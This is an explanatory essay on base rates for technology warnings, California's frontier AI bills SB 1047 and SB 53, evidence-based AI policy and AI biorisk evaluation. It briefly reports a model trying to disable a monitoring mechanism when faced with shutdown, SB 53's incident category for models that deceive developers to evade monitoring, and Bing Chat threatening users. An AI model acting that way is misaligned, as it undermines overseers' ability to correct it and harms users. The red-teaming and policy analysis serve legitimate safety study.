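Fears about recombinant DNA faded once biologists had worked with it for a few years, and some commentators think that nearly all fears about new technology end this way. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper by Grady and Castro for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. First, alarmists start to warn about an invention that few people know about. Panic then rises as journalists, politicians and threatened industries repeat the warnings. It subsides when people use the invention and like it, and finally the alarmists move on to something newer. Grady and Castro concluded that lawmakers should hold off on any rules aimed at generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, until the panic passed.

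Printed books, recorded sound and film all drew early warnings. American newspapers in the 1880s blamed cheap novels when boys ran away from home. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for murders and suicides, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay.

These examples all come from publishing and entertainment, where people mostly feared for morals, taste and jobs. They don't include harmful products such as asbestos or thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Because the list was limited to fears that faded, it can't show how often fears fade, and some of the fears on it were partly right. Sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, and Grady and Castro themselves accept that the composer John Philip Sousa had a legitimate complaint in 1908 about companies that copied music without paying for it. Some fears about generative AI have also come true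 since 2023, such as fraud and fake intimate images.

The usual reply to the claim that people overreact to new technology is that some alarms were justified. *Aren’t people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, on the website of the 2025 book about superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that people often overreact, but gives CFCs as an example of a real danger and concludes that each case has to be judged on its details. That is true, but officials have to decide how seriously to take a warning before most of the details are known. A base rate, the share of similar warnings that proved true, would help them, and two studies come close to measuring one.

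### Mazur's 31 warnings

For *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 health warnings from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless rather than choosing his own examples. Lawless had collected public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, and the warnings included ones about fluoridated water and nuclear weapons testing. A Resources for the Future seminar notice, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), also lists thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and oral contraceptives. Mazur wanted old cases because scientists had already had 30 to 50 years to settle them.

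He judged each warning by what scientists later learned about the hazard. He also recorded who had raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had, and how the media covered it. He then looked for early signs that separated the true warnings from the false ones.

Eighteen of the 31 warnings (58%) proved valid, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published it. The cases are not a random sample of all warnings. Even if they were, a sample this small would be consistent with anywhere from about 41% to 74% of all warnings proving valid.

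The source of a warning was the clearest early sign of whether it would prove true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates, so fewer than half of the warnings from officials and advocates were true. One plausible reason is that colleagues and journal reviewers had weeded out many weak claims before the scientists' results became news.

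Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be true as those with routine coverage, so heavy or alarmed coverage is not a sign that a danger is imaginary, contrary to what the tech panic argument might suggest.

The pesticide DDT was an exception to both rules. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) made it notorious, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her readers also remembered recent alarms about thalidomide and about weedkiller on cranberries. An official who applied Mazur's signs mechanically would have given her book too little weight.

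Mazur found these signs in the same 31 cases he used to demonstrate them, so some may be due to chance, and all need testing on other cases. His sample also includes only warnings that became public controversies. A reviewer quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book pointed out that no comparable study covers warnings that got no hype, went unheeded and later proved true. Counting those warnings might change the share that proved true.

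### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

While preparing the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of missed warnings, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, precautions that had proved unnecessary. They received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for such cases and published the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner expanded this work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second volume in 2013.

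The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. Most of the cases came from a few books, including Mazur's.

A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions:

- Authorities suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. A decision to study the risk further did not count.
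- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, and finally at journal articles. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
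| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power, if critics consider accidents but ignore waste |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

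Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the United States required a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind the rats' cancer appears not to operate in humans, and the government dropped the requirement.

Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved few new uses until the 1980s, although reviews found the food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner classify the warning as a false alarm only for consumers, because they could not rule out risks to workers at irradiation plants.

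Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, ruined a large part of the American maize harvest in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and had farmers plant more maize in 1971. It did return, but it did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

Saccharin is the only one of the four cases in which officials put a new restriction on a widely used product, and the restriction was a label. With swine flu and the maize fungus, the government overprepared for a natural hazard. The four cases therefore provide little evidence about needless bans on useful things, the mistake that critics of technology regulation fear most.

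### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

Officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains usually appeared in small numbers at the end of one flu season and spread widely the next, and no new strain was known to have appeared without a major epidemic. Some scientists thought that virulent strains came back after 60 or 70 years, and 58 years had passed since 1918. Others saw an eleven-year cycle in the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968, although that would put the next epidemic in 1979.

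In March, most of the government's vaccine advisers wanted to vaccinate everyone as soon as possible. One adviser, wary of putting foreign material into 200 million people, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The minutes show no real discussion of this idea. By some accounts, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), talked it over with a few members during a break, and they rejected it because distribution would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the large outbreaks began.

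Sencer recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and leave the states to plan the vaccinations, at a cost of about $135 million. The milder of the two previous pandemics, in 1968, had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. A programme that could prevent the full $3.9 billion loss would have been worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5% (135 ÷ 3,900). If it could prevent only half the loss, the chance would have needed to be above about 7%. These figures leave out the lives saved, which would strengthen the case for vaccination, and the side effects, which would weaken it.

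President Gerald Ford met leading experts on 24 March, and they all supported the campaign. Many of them felt he had already decided. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. Congress approved the money with little debate.

Evidence against a pandemic then began to appear. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested the disease would be mild. The programme's scientists reportedly knew about the British result, but vaccinations went ahead in October.

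By mid-December, about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The CDC suspended the campaign after receiving reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Six of the patients had died. The syndrome affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine cannot have stopped it. The campaign cost federal, state and local agencies about $125 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and compensation and legal costs probably came to another $100 million. The government did gain a national disease surveillance system, and doctors learned a good deal about Guillain-Barré syndrome.

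Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That is a good defence of buying the vaccine in March but a weaker one of injecting it in October, when eight months had passed without any sign of the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. Storing the vaccine would still have cost much of the money, but it would have made nobody ill. However, if the virus had returned, some people would have died waiting to be vaccinated.

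### Why 4 in 88 is not the rate of false alarms

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Their figure of about 5% is the share of complaints about over-regulation that met their definition of a false positive, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate would require starting from a full set of warnings, as Mazur tried to do.

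The result also depends heavily on the definition of a false positive, which excludes the 11 alarms that led to no regulation, even when the danger was imaginary. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Other warnings in this category were true, such as the warning about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections in many women.

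The 32 cases in which "the jury is still out" are not evidence of danger either. It is very hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Open cases can become clearer with time. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

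The rate of false alarms depends heavily on how these categories are counted. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false positives, 4 (12.5%) were false positives. If every open case and every unregulated alarm were also false, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53%. That is too high, since the 47 include the Dalkon Shield, a real risk, but the list alone can't show where the true rate lies between these two figures.

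Some critics also dispute the 28 "real" risks. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. In his view, such criteria can make a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, which is questionable because food regulators consider it safe in ordinary amounts. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but think the main finding would still hold.

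The way the cases were collected could bias the result in either direction. Warnings that everybody accepts as true don't appear on a list of alleged false alarms, so the list may exaggerate how often warnings are false. But the list can also miss false alarms, because some needless precautions leave no trace. R. L. Maynard, who reviewed the European Environment Agency's first volume, pointed out that companies may abandon harmless drugs after a worrying laboratory test, and nobody finds out that the drugs were safe.

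Regulators' reluctance to act may also explain the low number of false positives. Hansen and Tickner note that slow procedures, lawsuits and pressure from industry discourage agencies from acting on weak evidence. The number might rise if agencies acted on weaker evidence than they do now.

Books about ignored experts have the opposite bias, because they rarely cover experts who were ignored and wrong. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy describe people who correctly predicted disasters, and use their stories to judge warnings about future dangers. A review by NDU Press (2017) notes that the book focuses on scientists at prestigious institutions, which fits Mazur's findings. But Bayesian Investor (2018), a personal blog, points out that the book pays little attention to failed warnings, such as the "population bomb" prediction of growing famines from the 1970s, and expresses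 doubt that its advice would prevent similar mistakes.

The blog also lists the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, as a failed warning. But programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the lack of major disruption does not show that the danger was imaginary. Anyone counting true warnings has to judge whether the hazard was real, because acting on a warning may prevent the harm that would have proved it right.

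### Warnings about a technology without close precedent

Mazur's 58% is a better starting point than assuming that new technology always causes panic or that the people who warn about it are always right. However, it does not transfer directly to advanced AI. Both studies mainly cover chemicals, medicines, food and radiation, which scientists can test on animals or study in people with different levels of exposure. Many of the feared effects of AI depend on systems that don't exist yet, so they are much harder to test.

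The base rate also depends on what AI is compared with. Someone who compares it with novels and jazz will expect the fears to fade, unlike someone who compares it with asbestos and thalidomide. The historical record is no help in judging predictions of human extinction. Nobody would have survived to record a correct one, so every past prediction must be either false or still open, however large the danger was.

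Mazur's finding about sources is probably more useful than his overall rate, because it concerns how people produced a warning rather than which product it was about. A university group that measures a dangerous capability in a model resembles the scientific sources whose warnings did well in his sample, but an open letter signed by the same scientists does not, because it is not a report of research. AI companies are harder to place because they do much of the relevant research but also sell the systems, and may gain from making them look safe or powerful.

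His finding about isolated warnings counts somewhat against warnings about AI, which usually appear when the news is already full of similar ones. This finding deserves less weight than the one about sources, because Carson's warning about DDT also came amid other alarms.

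## California's frontier AI bills and the demand for evidence

The California legislature passed bills in 2024 and 2025 to prevent kinds of catastrophe that AI had never caused. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced both bills, which dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, partly because he wanted a law based on evidence. Exactly a year later he signed the second, SB 53, although no such catastrophe had happened in the meantime.

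### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. A chip doing a quadrillion calculations a second would take over 3,000 years to do that many, so only companies with many thousands of chips could have trained such a model.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone make. The term also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

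Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found without such a model. This exception tested for marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what existing tools already make possible.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down quickly and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. From 2026 the developer would also have needed an independent audit every year. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a summary in a database of AI laws.

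These duties were mostly process regulation, which covers how developers work and what they must record or report. SB 1047 also contained substantive regulation, which limits what people may build, sell or do. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

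### The argument over evidence in 2024

Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties or helped create weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there was ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored.

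Lofgren also argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill. Developers had no standard tests for reliably determining whether a model could cause critical harm, and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished the guidance that the bill relied on. A week later she and seven other House Democrats from California made similar points to Newsom, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) describes.

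A lack of victims and a lack of reliable tests are different problems. A law can prevent a harm that has never happened, as the American ban on CFC sprays was meant to do. But if nobody can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, a developer can't know whether it is allowed to release its model, and a court can't easily decide whether the developer broke the law. The lack of reliable tests was a stronger objection to SB 1047 than the lack of victims, because the bill's release ban depended on a judgement of risk.

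Industry groups focused on the lack of victims. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of technology companies and trade groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said that nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. The lack of casualties was real, but it would have lasted until the first disaster, so it could not show whether a preventive law was needed.

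Lofgren also objected to the bill because she feared that companies would stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. But she supported its protections for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing centre.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that the developers themselves acknowledged these risks. He cited OpenAI and Anthropic documents that named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat, and biologists impressed and alarmed by the knowledge in recent models. His evidence was laboratory tests and expert opinion, and he did not claim to have any recorded cases.

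On standards, Wiener noted that NIST had just published a detailed draft and that the largest developers had already promised to do such tests, both to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. He wrote that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass a law. He also listed nine other bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms that California was considering separately. The list was a good answer to the charge of neglecting observed risks, since one bill doesn't have to cover everything.

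The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the lawyer Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported him. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum" and stressed that it did not require a licence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

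### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that any approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". These statements are compatible if evidence includes tests and trends as well as actual harm, and he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he did not say what result would justify a law, so his demand was open-ended, like Kehoe's promise about leaded petrol in 1925.

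His main specific objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. His warning about small models was itself a prediction without recorded cases, and it was an argument for a broader law than the one he was rejecting.

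He also warned against holding back innovation, and began the message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. He therefore treated observed risks as ready for legislation and sent the evidence-light ones to a group of experts.

Lofgren welcomed the veto. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of these criticisms while legislators could still change it.

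### The California Report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead the expert group. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) did not endorse or oppose any bill, but they rejected the idea that only recorded harm counts as evidence. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

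They recommended using a wide range of evidence, including computer simulations, comparisons with older technologies and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. In their historical cases, tobacco and oil companies had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. AI developers likewise knew the most about their own models. On a transparency index, major developers scored an average of 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for their models' effects on the world.

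The group concluded that some evidence had become stronger since the veto. In one set of tests, which simulated a threat to shut down OpenAI's o1 model if it pursued its goal, the model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs. Developers had also reported rising scores on tests related to biological weapons. Bommasani and his colleagues did not think such laboratory results showed an immediate danger, and the risks had not yet harmed anyone.

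They partly answered Newsom's objection to size thresholds, calling them imperfect but necessary and advising officials to revise both the numbers and what they measure as the technology changes. Their main proposals were public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside testing and a system for reporting harm, all of which would produce evidence for later decisions.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener turned much of this advice into SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares SB 53 with the bill Newsom had vetoed. It uses *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53's final text.

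| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ calculations and who have annual revenue over $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
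| Releasing a model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer publishes a report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Liability | State could sue over harm or imminent threats | Civil penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the law's rules |

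SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they then apply, how they protect the model from theft and how they handle incidents. The law leaves developers to set the danger levels themselves, but requires them to follow their framework and review it every year.

If a developer's framework specifies the safeguard that will follow a particular test result, SB 53 makes that conditional commitment legally binding. However, the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

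When large developers release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far third parties were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because a model can cause harm before it is released. Smaller developers of frontier models publish a simpler report.

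All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The law protects employees who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports and monthly updates on any investigation. The law also revives the plan for a public computing centre, CalCompute.

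SB 53 keeps a version of the marginal-risk exception. A developer need not count the risk from information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad, adaptable type of model behind most current AI products). A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's foundation model gives the same one.

### Why disclosure passed where liability had failed

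Both bills passed the legislature, but Newsom signed only SB 53, which avoided Lofgren's strongest objection to SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required a developer to know whether its model posed an unreasonable risk, which no test could settle. SB 53 instead requires the developer to report what tests it ran and what it found, which it can do even when the tests are poor.

A false alarm would also do less harm under SB 53. If the feared risks prove unfounded, companies will have written some unnecessary documents, whereas SB 1047 might have delayed useful models or made companies liable for unlikely harms. And because SB 53 followed advice Newsom had commissioned, the bill was easier for him to accept.

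Legislators also weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the law relies mainly on publicity and companies' concern for their reputations.

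SB 53 requires developers to report fewer kinds of incidents than SB 1047 would have, so less can be learned from the reports. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the escape of a model or the failure of important controls. That would have covered many near misses. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The legislature made reporting most near misses voluntary, although they are some of the best evidence available about a danger that has caused no disasters.

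### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers were having the same argument in more general terms. In 2024, seventeen of them, including Rishi Bommasani, Li and others who later worked on the California Report, called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies, which would be costly or hard to reverse. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, opposing any new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems.

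*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how its choices had led to it.

Other evidence is missing because the effects are hard to measure. Researchers can easily detect when a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The subtler associations that remain, such as the words a model tends to connect with different groups, are harder to detect. Safety tests may also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many safety benchmarks mostly tracked models' general capabilities.

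Their third source of bias is reliance on precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. AI developers may likewise mistake a short record without disasters for proof of safety.

Industry also pays for much of the research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports that 88% of AI faculty members at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This does not show that their results are wrong. Hiscott also notes that some AI leaders emphasise the dangers of their products, possibly to persuade governments that only their companies can manage those dangers. Industry money could therefore bias the evidence towards alarm as well as reassurance.

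To show how calls for evidence can cause delay, Casper and colleagues put a sentence from a letter by Lofgren and other representatives next to statements from a 1965 tobacco hearing and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because people who are right to doubt a warning use the same words. In Mazur's sample, 13 of the 31 warnings turned out to be false. Their argument is stronger on what governments should do when evidence is missing.

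Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as a rule that packets must list nutrition facts. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban. For process rules they think "the exact opposite applies", because making companies test, record and report is a way to reduce ignorance. Without required disclosure, regulators would not get the evidence they are waiting for.

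They propose 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. On a rough comparison, SB 53 covers about six of the 15: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

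The two sides are much closer on this list than the tone of their dispute suggests. The 2024 article ended with four broad milestones that Casper and colleagues called "unworkably vague", but the California Report recommends most of the same kinds of measures as they do. It also warns that companies have distorted evidence to avoid regulation. Both groups want governments to act now to gather more evidence.

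The two groups still differ about marginal risk and about stronger rules. Bommasani and his colleagues use marginal risk to direct effort towards problems that AI makes worse. Casper and colleagues worry that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so requiring them before acting could delay action indefinitely. Both concerns are reasonable, and they are easiest to reconcile if regulators use marginal risk to choose rules but do not require an estimate of it before adopting any. Neither group specifies how much evidence would justify a ban on releasing a dangerous model, the question SB 1047 raised.

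### Whether process rules really cost little

The case for acting early depends on process rules imposing little burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" and note that leading developers had already promised to assess risks, but they do not estimate the burden.

SB 53's direct costs are probably small for the companies that have its main duties. Suppose compliance took 20 specialists who each cost $400,000 a year. The total of $8 million would be 1.6% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.04% for one that takes in $20 billion. The same staff would be a heavy burden for a small company, which is why the revenue threshold matters.

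Legal exposure may burden developers more than paperwork does. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues want disclosure rules partly because this exposure gives a company that has recorded a danger a strong incentive to fix it. But a developer that expects trouble from bad results could also choose easier tests. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to developers, so a company that tests more carefully than its competitors may publish a more alarming report.

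A process rule also becomes much more burdensome when somebody can withhold approval at the end of the process, as EU governments did with genetically modified crops. SB 53 has no approval step, but industry groups still fought over its process rules, which suggests that they expected those rules to be a burden or to lead to stricter ones.

Casper and colleagues accept that disclosure could lead to tougher laws, but they argue that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This is a good answer when the information is accurate and people read it calmly, but it is weaker for a dreaded risk, because one alarming report can prompt a reaction out of proportion to what it shows.

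### The first reports

The California Report mentioned in June 2025 that Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require safety plans and annual outside audits. California later dropped its own audit requirement. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

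California's first official summaries are due from the same date. The Office of Emergency Services will have to give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will have to do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still make sense. Until the summaries appear, the public can read the developers' own frameworks and model reports, but the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

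If the first summary lists few or no incidents, it will be hard to interpret. Developers may have had a safe year, or they may have had escapes and control failures that did not have to be reported because they injured nobody.

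## AI and biological weapons, a risk without an incident

Both of California's bills aimed to prevent mass casualties from weapons made with help from AI, and developers and officials often give biological weapons as the example. No public record shows that anyone has carried out a biological attack with AI's help. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said he gave this misuse of AI the greatest weight, but that it was "not yet realised", as LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports. He also said that MI5 had caught suspects using AI to improve their reconnaissance and means of attack, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Other known cases don't involve biology either. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a review of terrorists' use of chatbots,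 opens with a teenager in Montreal who allegedly used AI in planning a school attack.

The absence of a serious biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is weak evidence of safety, because such attacks were already rare. Suppose that, without AI, one happened every 25 years on average. The chance of four years without an attack would then be about 85%. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 73%, so four years without an attack is little evidence against such an increase. The record may also be incomplete, since a deliberate release can look like a natural outbreak and governments may keep foiled plots secret.

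### From a model's knowledge to an attack

Because there are no AI-assisted biological attacks to count, researchers have to break the risk into the steps that would lead to one and test each step separately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calls this converting capability evaluations to risk assessments.

| Link | Evidence that tests it | What remains open |
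|---|---|---|
| The model has correct and relevant knowledge | Written tests, with experts' scores for comparison | Whether a novice could ask for it and use it |
| The model shares that knowledge in conversation | Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker | Whether the person could have found it elsewhere |
| A person gets further with the model than without it | Controlled trials | Whether that person could manage without a supplied laboratory |
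| Someone who wants to do harm gets materials, succeeds and avoids arrest | Police cases, intelligence and history | How better AI would change the number of attempts |

Models do best at the first link. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But experts wrote those questions in technical language. A novice might not know what to ask, or might not notice a wrong answer.

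Red-teaming has produced the most alarming reports. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes how several biosecurity specialists told the New York Times in April 2026 that chatbots on the market had given them detailed and dangerous advice. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had tested one model for its developer before release. He said it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", and he thought the safeguards the company then added were insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. In Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, an Anthropic manager distinguishes between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act.

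Relman and the companies may both be right. A specialist can tell good advice from nonsense, so his alarm is evidence that the answers were worrying. But he had years of training, and the reports include no comparison with someone who had only a search engine. He also refused to name the pathogen or the company for fear of inspiring an attack. That was responsible, but it means outsiders can't check his judgement.

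Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the last link depends on whom the tools help most. Few people are trained to attempt such work, so a model that helped only trained biologists would add far fewer potential attackers than one that helped anybody.

### The early studies and their missing comparison

The studies that first drew attention to this danger tested only the first two links. In a 2023 exercise, groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic and got relevant answers. In a second study that year, researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2, an open model, and gave it to people with some training in biology. The participants found some, but not all, of the information they would have needed. Neither study had a comparison group that worked without a chatbot.

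Headlines went much further. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected several, including one in Vox that warned that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy".

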